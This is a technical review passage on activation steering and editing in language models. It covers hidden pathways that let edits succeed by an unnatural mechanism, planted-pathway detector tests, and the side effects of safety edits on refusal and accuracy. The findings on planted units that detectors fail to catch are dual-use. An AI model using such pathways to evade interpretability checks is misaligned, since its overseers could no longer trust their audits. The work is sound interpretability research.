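Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it undermines the conclusion an experimenter wants to draw. The main way this can happen is through a hidden pathway, a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an edit. They give an example with three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

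unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is s = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows what happens when we add s to the two activations of class B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
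| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + s | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + s | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The steering vector moves both activations to class A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the units end up exactly as they are for a natural member of class A, so everything after them is natural too. Both edited activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance at the edited layer cannot be used to tell which edit used the hidden pathway.

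Grant and colleagues suggest checking for hidden pathways by moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the natural members of class A. If the edit then stops working, they conclude that it had worked because it departed from natural activations. In this example, however, the check moves both edited activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero. It therefore cancels both edits, although only one of them produced an unnatural state.

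### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues had already described a hidden pathway in a simpler network. That network turns an input x into (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The coordinate h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to act as if the input were 5. Copying h₃ from a run with input 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. In the second case, the difference in h₁ between the runs pushes the dormant h₂ away from zero. An experimenter who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

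Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. It normally continues with "Mary". They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order removed 47% of the model's preference for the correct name. When they first removed the direction's null-space part, which has no effect on its own, the same edit removed 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a comparable test. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers, partly because they produced it even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

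Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary along null directions, so a direction the model really uses will often have a null-space part. In the simple network, removing this part from the direction of h₃ leaves only 20% of its effect (the output is 1.8 instead of 5), so the test would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

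That figure depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing its null-space part, which shortens it to 0.45 of its original length. If we restore it to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, copying along it gives the full 5. They say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. The direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the test as well, so we cannot settle the dispute with the simple network.

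Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The trained direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that the figure should be low because several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. Neither group could check its interpretation against a model whose true mechanism was known.

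### Planted pathways with a known answer

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide that check by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

max(0, uᵀx − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of uᵀx on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes uᵀx past b switches the unit on, which can then push the model towards one of the answers.

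The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after ones such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including patches, steering by differences of averages, and DAS. They compared the models' answers with the pathways on and off, and counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

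They planted four kinds of pathway. Three should be visible in individual neurons: new neurons that are normally silent, extra input to one existing neuron, and extra input spread over 64 neurons. The fourth, called in-range, spreads the input over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron's value within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen compare detectors of wrong-mechanism successes by their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

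Two common measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat patch fitted to nearby ones (local PCA), were poor at distinguishing edits that worked by the wrong mechanism from those that worked by the right one. On the pronoun task, their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and in Qwen it was never above 0.50. Edits that worked by the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than those that worked by the right one.

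Liu and Chen suggest this happens because a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. Distance was more informative when they included failed edits, with a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for identifying edits where the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer.

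These results weaken a common defence of editing experiments, which is that similarly large edits elsewhere did not have the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits at two neighbouring token positions moved activations similarly far, but only edits at one position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that distance alone did not cause the effect. It does not rule out a hidden pathway that only edits at the effective position can reach, although the experiments also used other methods, such as blocking attention.

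### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector, hidden-pathway contribution, runs the edited model again while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The score is how much this weakens the model's preference for its answer, divided by the typical strength of that preference on natural prompts. An edit in the null-space scores zero because it does not change later activity.

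A second version first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat patch fitted to similar natural activations, then applies the limits. This could detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. The table gives the AUROC among successful edits, with the range across the three visible kinds of pathway.

| Model and task | Visible: nearest neighbour | Visible: range limits | In-range: nearest neighbour | In-range: range limits | In-range: patch and limits |
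|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
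| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because limiting a normally silent neuron to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the same method Liu and Chen used to determine the right answer. They describe these pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test. On the in-range pathways, the version with the patch did fairly well on most models but failed on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen. Both versions limit only MLP neurons at the final token, so they would miss pathways that run through attention or other positions.

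### Optimised edits and the planted pathways

DAS often used the planted pathways instead of the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns depended mainly on those pathways. On verbs, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less.

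Directions trained before the pathways existed could also trigger them. When Liu and Chen applied these edits at up to four times their normal strength, 31% to 77% of the successes on pronouns depended mainly on visible pathways. This favors small edits, because a planted unit stays off until an edit pushes its input beyond the natural range.

In GPT-2, they also trained DAS with a penalty for moving later activity away from what is natural for the intended answer. On pronouns with visible pathways, its success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The penalty therefore helped a great deal, at least in this small model, but not when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine information. DAS then succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its successes still depended on the pathways.

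### How often the problem appears in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore applied the range limits to successful edits in the original models. They counted an edit as suspicious if the limits removed more than the typical natural preference for an answer. For patching, steering by differences of averages, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits were suspicious in any model and task.

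They then looked for hidden pathways by preventing DAS from using its usual direction or the leading directions of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one leading direction excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes was suspicious. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information often extends beyond the few directions an experimenter identifies.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 30% to 32% of successful verb edits and 12% to 14% of successful pronoun edits looking suspicious when one or four leading directions were excluded. The suspicious edits were all at the final token, and they pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range instead of activating inactive ones. Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because the original model has no planted pathway to switch off. The limits can also exaggerate the problem if later layers respond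 to the limits themselves.

The low rates elsewhere cover only what this check can detect. In models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways, which combine ordinary neuron values in unusual ways. Such combinations could therefore be common in unmodified models without appearing in these results.

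### Edits meant only to control behaviour

These studies test claims about mechanism, and a safety edit does not have to support one, so the rates at which edits succeed by the wrong mechanism are not failure rates for safety edits. If an edit makes a model refuse a dangerous request through a hidden pathway, the model has still refused. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural computation may be fine when the claim is only that an edit can control behaviour. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about editing facts, where the purpose is to change the model.

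Distance from natural activations may still help predict collateral damage, despite the low AUROCs. Liu and Chen measured a choice between two words, not whether the edited model could still do arithmetic or write fluently. Their results are compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that moving steered activations back towards natural ones made the text more fluent.

An edit can also control a behaviour from a place with no special connection to it. Wang and Veitch (2025, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. With ordinary steering vectors, heads chosen by probes worked much better than random ones. With trained edits, random heads often worked just as well, and 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads were as effective on their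 own. An edit can also fail at a place that is linked to the behaviour. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that subtracting a direction at layers linked to sign errors in mathematics changed the answers of four models but had almost no effect in a fifth, Phi.

However, the mechanism may affect how well an edit works in new situations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. The main model's next state followed from the edited one in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

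Ordinary steering behaved differently. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector to restore the correct behaviour. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between activations on shuffled and correct examples. Shortening them to the natural length removed nearly all of their effect. In a separate test without a steering vector, they replaced the activation at that layer with the natural one from the correct prompt, which also had almost no effect. The replacement may have failed partly because it changed only the last token, while earlier positions still held the shuffled examples.

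When the researchers changed which words stood for which answers, the unedited models followed the new labels, but steering still pushed the models partly toward the old words. A safety edit with this weakness might make a model say "Sorry" in English without making it refuse in a language or format where refusals use other words.

Hidden pathways can also change behaviour in contexts that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues extend their three-unit network with a third class, C, and a signal c from the context. After the edit that switches on the silent unit, the network outputs class A as intended while c is below 0.75, but class C when c is higher. Without the edit, the network outputs class C only if c exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a weak signal would conclude that the edit worked and had no side effects. Keeping edited activations closer to natural ones reduces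 this risk, but Grant and colleagues warn that it does not eliminate hidden pathways, and that testing every context is infeasible.

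## Loss of capabilities, and edits confined to fewer places

Nobody can test an edited model in every context, so researchers estimate collateral damage from a few standard tests. Whether an edit looks harmless can depend on which tests they choose and how strongly they steer the model.

### What each test can miss

The most common test compares accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K before and after the edit. It covers only questions with a known correct answer.

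Perplexity on ordinary text takes less compute to measure. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The average can hide serious errors. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains one digit that requires arithmetic, and an edit lowers the probability of the correct digit from 90% to 1% without affecting the other tokens. Perplexity rises by less than 5%, although the model can no longer do the sum.

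Many studies also have another language model score the steered text for fluency or coherence. This catches repetition and gibberish, but it can miss fluent wrong answers, such as the arithmetic errors made by O'Brien and colleagues' steered model.

A safety edit may also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with about 1,000 requests that look risky but are safe. Llama-2-7B refused 60% of them before any edit and 76% under strong steering. Ong and colleagues counted side effects on other behaviours, but such a count misses changes in any behaviour that wasn't checked.

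Even a test of the target behaviour can be misleading. Sun and colleagues measured truthfulness by whether a model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one. One version of their edit raised Llama-3-8B's score from 40% to 58%, the highest of any version they tried, but reduced its accuracy to zero on all three general benchmarks. The test did not require the model to write anything, so a badly damaged model could still score well.

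### Comparing edits with the same effect

Stronger steering usually increases both the intended effect and the damage, so comparing methods at equal strength can favour the weaker one. For example, two methods might each reduce unsafe answers in proportion to their strength but reduce accuracy in proportion to the square of their strength, as a quadratic measure of disruption would predict.

| Method | Strength | Reduction in unsafe answers | Loss of accuracy |
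|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 points | 1 point |
| B | 1 | 30 points | 4 points |
| A | 3 | 30 points | 9 points |

When both methods reduce unsafe answers by 30 points, method A lowers accuracy by 9 points and method B by 4. At strength 1, however, A seems gentler, and dividing the accuracy loss by the effect also favours A, with 0.10 against 0.13. If the loss is proportional to the square of the effect, dividing the loss by that square gives the same ratio at every strength, which is 0.010 for A and 0.0044 for B.

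Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing damage at equal effect, or effect at equal damage. When both methods made Llama-2-7B refuse about 66% of harmless requests, ordinary steering made it refuse 60.5% of jailbreak attempts, while Sun and colleagues' method made it refuse 88.1%. Plotting the whole trade-off as the strength of the edit varies is better still, because the methods' ranking may change along the curve.

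A match in one setting may not hold in another. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering strength almost entirely in single-turn chat, although models increasingly run as agents that use tools. Combining edits creates a similar problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, up to four at a time, and found that the intended traits and the coherence of the text weakened as more vectors were combined.

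### A formula for the loss of usefulness

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues propose a formula for how steering strength affects a model. They take a prompt with two prepared answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. They define preference as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log-odds of their combined probability. The definition of utility assumes that both answers are sensible and differ only in the concept.

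They also assume that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional region, and that later layers become less reliable as an edited activation moves away from it. They model this reliability as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/w)^(−k)

where α is the steering strength, α₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, and w and k determine how fast reliability falls. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of α₀, w and k. The predicted curves are

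utility = uD(α) + c

preference = (aα + b)D(α) + c′

where the other letters are constants. Utility only decays, whereas preference first rises with aα and then falls back as D shrinks. For example, let α₀ = 0, w = 4, k = 1 and b = 0. At strengths 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the gain in preference is 0.8a, a and 0.8a. Steering at strength 4 then achieves no more than steering at strength 1, but does much more damage.

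Sun and colleagues saw a similar result when they steered Llama-2-70B to refuse jailbreaks. Without steering, the model refused 67% of them and averaged 52% accuracy on three benchmarks. At strengths 1, 1.5 and 2, it refused 79%, 79% and 58%, while its average accuracy fell to 48%, 38% and 23%. The strongest setting therefore left the model less safe and less capable than no steering.

Xu and colleagues fitted their curves to two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. They tried steering vectors and two ways of changing weights. Each method's average R² was 0.98 or 0.99 for utility and between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference. Most fits to separate test prompts also had an R² above 0.95, though one preference fit had an R² of only 0.70.

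These fits are good, but they provide little evidence about why utility falls. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants, enough to fit many shapes that peak near zero and then level off. Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength but did not measure how far the activations were from natural ones. Their measure of utility would also fall if steering shifted the model toward a third, equally good answer.

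The curve also does not show which distance to use. When α₀ is zero and the strength is small, D is approximately 1 − kα²/w. Along a fixed steering vector s, every quadratic cost also grows with α², because (αs)ᵀM(αs) = α²sᵀMs. Squared length, the Σ cost, the squared Mahalanobis norm and the Fisher approximation are therefore all consistent with this shape. To choose between them, an experimenter has to vary the direction.

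The direction of the steering vector seems to matter. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors to separate the two prepared answers while keeping both of them probable. On ten concepts, the trained vectors scored about 1.65 out of 2 in both models on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency. The difference of averages scored 1.06 in one model and 1.00 in the other. The test had only 80 prompts, and another training method scored nearly as well.

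### Predicting damage when strength is fixed

A direct test of the distances would compare many edits that have the same effect on the target and check which distance best predicts the loss of accuracy. Existing experiments do only part of this. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation between the Σ cost and accuracy by varying the strength of the edit. Aparin and Gaintseva held length fixed, but had only two cases of each kind. Luo and colleagues compared edits at an equal level of the concept, but measured fluency rather than accuracy.

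One important kind of damage, to a model's refusal of harmful requests, has a much simpler predictor. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards behaviours such as sycophancy and self-awareness. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal, but many did. Steering Qwen-14B towards self-awareness increased its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 4% to 42%.

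Li and colleagues used the same range of strengths for every vector and calculated how quickly unsafe answers increased or decreased with strength. They compared this rate with the cosine between the vector and the model's refusal direction. With a simple jailbreak added to the requests, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in this rate in the five larger models, but only 2% in the smallest. Judging by the reported p-values, each fit used about nine vectors.

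Vectors made the models less safe if they pointed away from refusal and safer if they pointed towards it. One vector aligned with refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, typically changed by less than 5%, so testing only on these benchmarks would have shown little sign of these effects.

This suggests penalising movement along known directions. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, setting M to rrᵀ penalises only movement along r. An editor can then reduce the penalty to zero by replacing the steering vector s with s − (s·r)r. Li and colleagues made this change, and the average effect on unsafe answers shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Most of the side effect therefore remained, even though the overlap between s and r had predicted it well. They suggest that refusal depends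 on more than one direction, and that later layers may restore the removed component. If the first explanation is right, the cosine with r may partly reflect overlap with other refusal directions, and an editor would have to avoid movement along those too.

### Persona vectors at run time and during training

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 with two ways to suppress a trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs, or add it during further training and remove it afterwards. The second method, called preventative steering, works because the vector already supplies the trait during training, so training builds less of it into the weights. The final model needs no edit at run time. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) examined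 the method's side effects on benign training data and favoured it because it preserves MMLU accuracy.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For preventative steering, they trained the models on data that showed the trait. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so the method did almost no harm by these measures.

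Refusal changed much more. The table compares training on hallucination data without steering and with steering at the highest strength. "Attack success" is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that got a harmful answer, and "trait" is the final hallucination score.

| Model | Attack success: no steering | Attack success: strongest steering | Trait: strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
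| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector affected safety more than it affected hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had weakened refusal, and steering limited that damage. The side effect was helpful here, but with sycophancy, whether it helped depended on the benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while the score on another fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single training run.

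At run time, subtracting the vector brought both traits below 6% and kept coherence above 89% in every case except hallucination in Llama, where coherence dropped to 40% at the highest strength. Tang and colleagues did not measure MMLU for this method, and they could not compare the two methods at equal effect. They subtracted the vector from the original models, which had trait scores of 4% to 34%. Preventative steering started from scores of 89% to 100%, because the training data had raised them. The results therefore do not show whether steering during training damages capabilities less than steering at run time for the same reduction in a trait.

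### Editing fewer components

Another way to limit damage is to change fewer parts of the model. In the running example, the edit has to lower h₁ + h₂ by 2, and changing one coordinate is enough. The table compares the two single-coordinate edits with the shortest edit.

| Edit | Coordinates changed | Length | Σ cost | Cost under Σ⁻¹ | KL if G = diag(1, 4) | KL if G = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
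| (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 10 | 1.11 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 36 | 0.44 | 2 | 8 |
| (0, −2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Both sparse edits are longer than the shortest edit, and either can be the most disruptive of the three, depending on how disruption is measured. The number of coordinates an edit changes also depends on the choice of axes, so it is more natural to count parts that the network computes separately, such as attention heads and neurons.

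*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains edits with three aims: to swap the model's preference between two answers, to keep the KL divergence low, and to use as few adjustments as possible. Each adjustment multiplies one whole activation by a number. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, this takes at most 912 numbers, whereas a separate steering vector at each place takes 1,459,200. On two simple tasks, the two approaches achieved about the same tradeoff between effectiveness and KL divergence. But an edit that uses few numbers can still be large, because each number rescales all 1,600 entries of an activation. Doubling an activation, for example, adds a vector with the same norm as the activation itself.

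A method called AUSteer makes this gap between sparsity and size more extreme. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, rank individual entries of the activations by how consistently they are higher, or lower, for good answers than for bad ones. They then edit at most 100 entries, replacing each value x with

x + γx

where γ is the method's strength times the share of example pairs that point the same way. On average over five tests of common sense and arithmetic, the best version raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 56.0% to 61.3% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 78.2% to 84.0%. Methods that changed far more entries reached at most 59.5% and 82.1%.

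One of their best settings changes two entries at a strength of 100. The share of pairs is at least a half, barring ties, so each entry changes by at least 50 times its original value. If an activation had 4,096 entries of similar size, the edit's length would be at least about 71 times the size of a typical entry, and the whole activation's length would be 64 times that size, so an edit to two entries could be longer than the activation it changes.

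We can't judge side effects from the accuracy gains, because Feng and colleagues tuned the method for each task they tested. Sun and colleagues provide evidence on them by using AUSteer to make Llama-2-7B refuse jailbreaks. They also tested ITI, which steers selected attention heads, and their own method, which edits weights instead of activations. Average accuracy covers common sense, programming and arithmetic.

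| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Average accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9% | 35.5% | 24.1% |
| ITI, 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| ITI, 192 heads | 81.8% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| AUSteer, 100 entries | 77.2% | 30.2% | 20.1% |
| AUSteer, 2,000 entries | 87.5% | 16.0% | 6.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' weight edits | 88.2% | 28.0% | 18.9% |

The last two rows have nearly the same effect on safety, but AUSteer loses 19.5 points of average accuracy and the weight edits lose 7.5. With 100 entries, AUSteer does less damage but also prevents fewer jailbreaks.

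Sun and colleagues choose which weights to edit by comparing each attention head or neuron with the steering vector. Let g be the cosine between the vector and the component's average output. The size of the edit is

sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

The formula maximises the edit's total alignment with the steering vector, minus a penalty. The penalty is the threshold t times the sum of the absolute edit sizes, plus c/2 times the sum of their squares. The first term makes the edit sparse by leaving weakly related components unchanged, and the second keeps any of the remaining components from changing too much.

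A version without the threshold edited every component and left Llama-2-7B unable to refuse requests or do most other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the dense version of the truthfulness edit scored slightly higher than the sparse one on both truthfulness and general accuracy. The best edits for shortening a model's reasoning covered many neurons across many layers. Sparse edits suit some behaviours better than others, and they can still reduce other capabilities. In Llama-2-70B, they raised the refusal of jailbreaks from 67% to 97% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 48% to 27%.

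The method of choosing components also matters. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) selects attention heads by how strongly each one carries a concept into a long answer. For refusal, sycophancy and writing style in three models, steering a small set of these heads worked better than steering heads chosen with probes.

### Editing fewer tokens and fewer prompts

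An edit can also be sparse in time, leaving most tokens alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing methods. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, the gated version is

h + g(h)(T(h) − h)

where g(h) is between 0 and 1. The gate is a simple classifier at each layer that estimates how much the activation resembles those from toxic text. It multiplies the edit δ by nearly zero on most ordinary tokens and by nearly one on tokens that look toxic. The researchers trained it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones, using only the five leading directions of variation to avoid fitting noise.

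The neutral sentences determine what the gate protects. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues advise against using refusals as the neutral examples when the aim is to make a model refuse, because the gate could then treat all other text as needing correction.

They compared methods over a range of strengths, and also at a fixed limit on damage. For each method, the table gives the lowest toxicity reached while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3% in relative terms. CAST decides once per prompt whether to steer, and does so only if the prompt's activations resemble those of the kind of prompt it targets. The end-to-end maps are those of Rodríguez and colleagues.

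| Method | Qwen 1.5B: toxicity | Qwen 1.5B: MMLU | Gemma 2B: toxicity | Gemma 2B: MMLU | Qwen 7B: toxicity | Qwen 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 60.8% | 18.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% | 74.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 59.1% | 14.1% | 53.1% | 11.1% | 74.3% |
| Difference of averages | 13.7% | 60.0% | 4.5% | 51.8% | 14.2% | 73.1% |
| The same, with the gate | 8.6% | 59.8% | 3.5% | 51.8% | 9.8% | 73.0% |
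| End-to-end maps | 9.8% | 59.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 73.6% |
| The same, with the gate | 4.0% | 59.5% | 2.3% | 51.6% | 12.8% | 73.8% |

The gate lowered toxicity for both methods in all three models, with almost no change in MMLU accuracy. Deciding for each token was not always better than deciding for each prompt, though. In Qwen 7B, CAST had lower toxicity and higher MMLU accuracy than the gated end-to-end maps.

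Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. They steered a model away from bananas and then prompted it with "Once upon a time". Two of the three ordinary steering methods made the model write about computer code. With the gate, all three methods produced a story about an old man, as the unedited model did, even at twice the steering strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, one gated version avoided bananas by writing about numbered text files.

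Gating makes an edit act less often, but it doesn't make the edit smaller when it acts. If an edit acts on 2% of prompts and lowers accuracy by 20 points on those, the average loss is 0.4 points. MMLU questions and Wikipedia sentences contain little toxic text, so tests on them mostly measure whether the gate stays closed. To find the remaining damage, an experimenter would have to check whether the model still correctly answers harmless prompts that resemble the targeted ones, such as a toxicologist's question about poisons.

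## Which closeness suits the removal of unsafe behaviour

Anyone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous answers has to decide which kind of closeness to ask of an edit. A common recommendation is to keep the edited activation near those the model produces naturally. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Later layers are reliable only on familiar activations, meaning ones like those they received in training.
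2. Steering moves activations away from the familiar ones.
3. This departure is what costs the model its abilities.
4. The best safety edit therefore stays among familiar activations.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues assume the first three claims and show that curves based on these claims fit their data. They also say they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

### Later layers and unfamiliar activations

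Activations unlike those a layer received in training may cause failures, because training never optimised the layer to handle them. They don't always do so, since some changes have no effect on later layers and a model can occasionally recover from changes that do. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, strongly enough that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, with the edit still active. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. One trial paired a question about probability with an edit towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well.

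Steering seems to have made such recoveries harder. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its attempts succeeded. The later layers still worked on the edited activations, but less well, and the decline may come from the constant push towards the wrong topic rather than from unfamiliar activations. The claim that later layers are reliable only on familiar activations is therefore too strong, although they may well become less reliable as activations become less familiar.

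### Departure and damage

Whether an edit leaves the familiar region depends on how we define that region. If it contains only activations that some prompt produces exactly, then almost every steered activation falls outside it, however small the edit, by the theorem of Mishra and colleagues. If it contains all activations in areas of high density, short edits often stay inside, as all three edits from (3, 1) did in the running example. Shih and colleagues needed vectors so much longer than natural differences that the edited activations probably fall outside under any reasonable definition. We can therefore safely assume the second step for strong edits, but we need to check it for weak ones.

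The best evidence that unnatural activations cause damage comes from Luo and colleagues, whose denoiser made steered text more fluent by moving activations back towards natural ones. But they measured fluency, and much of the damage from safety edits is to arithmetic, knowledge or refusal.

Edits can also do damage without producing anything unnatural. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits that remove language-related information from activations. The most accurate edit gave more numerically correct answers, but the model switched to another language so often that fewer answers were both correct and in the requested language. A fluent answer in the wrong language would pass most tests of naturalness.

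*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a rival explanation for steering that fails or backfires. It attributes these failures to sharp curvature, which means that a small movement along certain directions changes the model's loss a lot. Curvature can be sharp even at a natural activation, so a short edit could do harm before it left the region of natural activations. Under both explanations, longer edits along a given direction should do more damage. Distinguishing them would require comparing edits that end equally far from natural activations but run along directions of different curvature.

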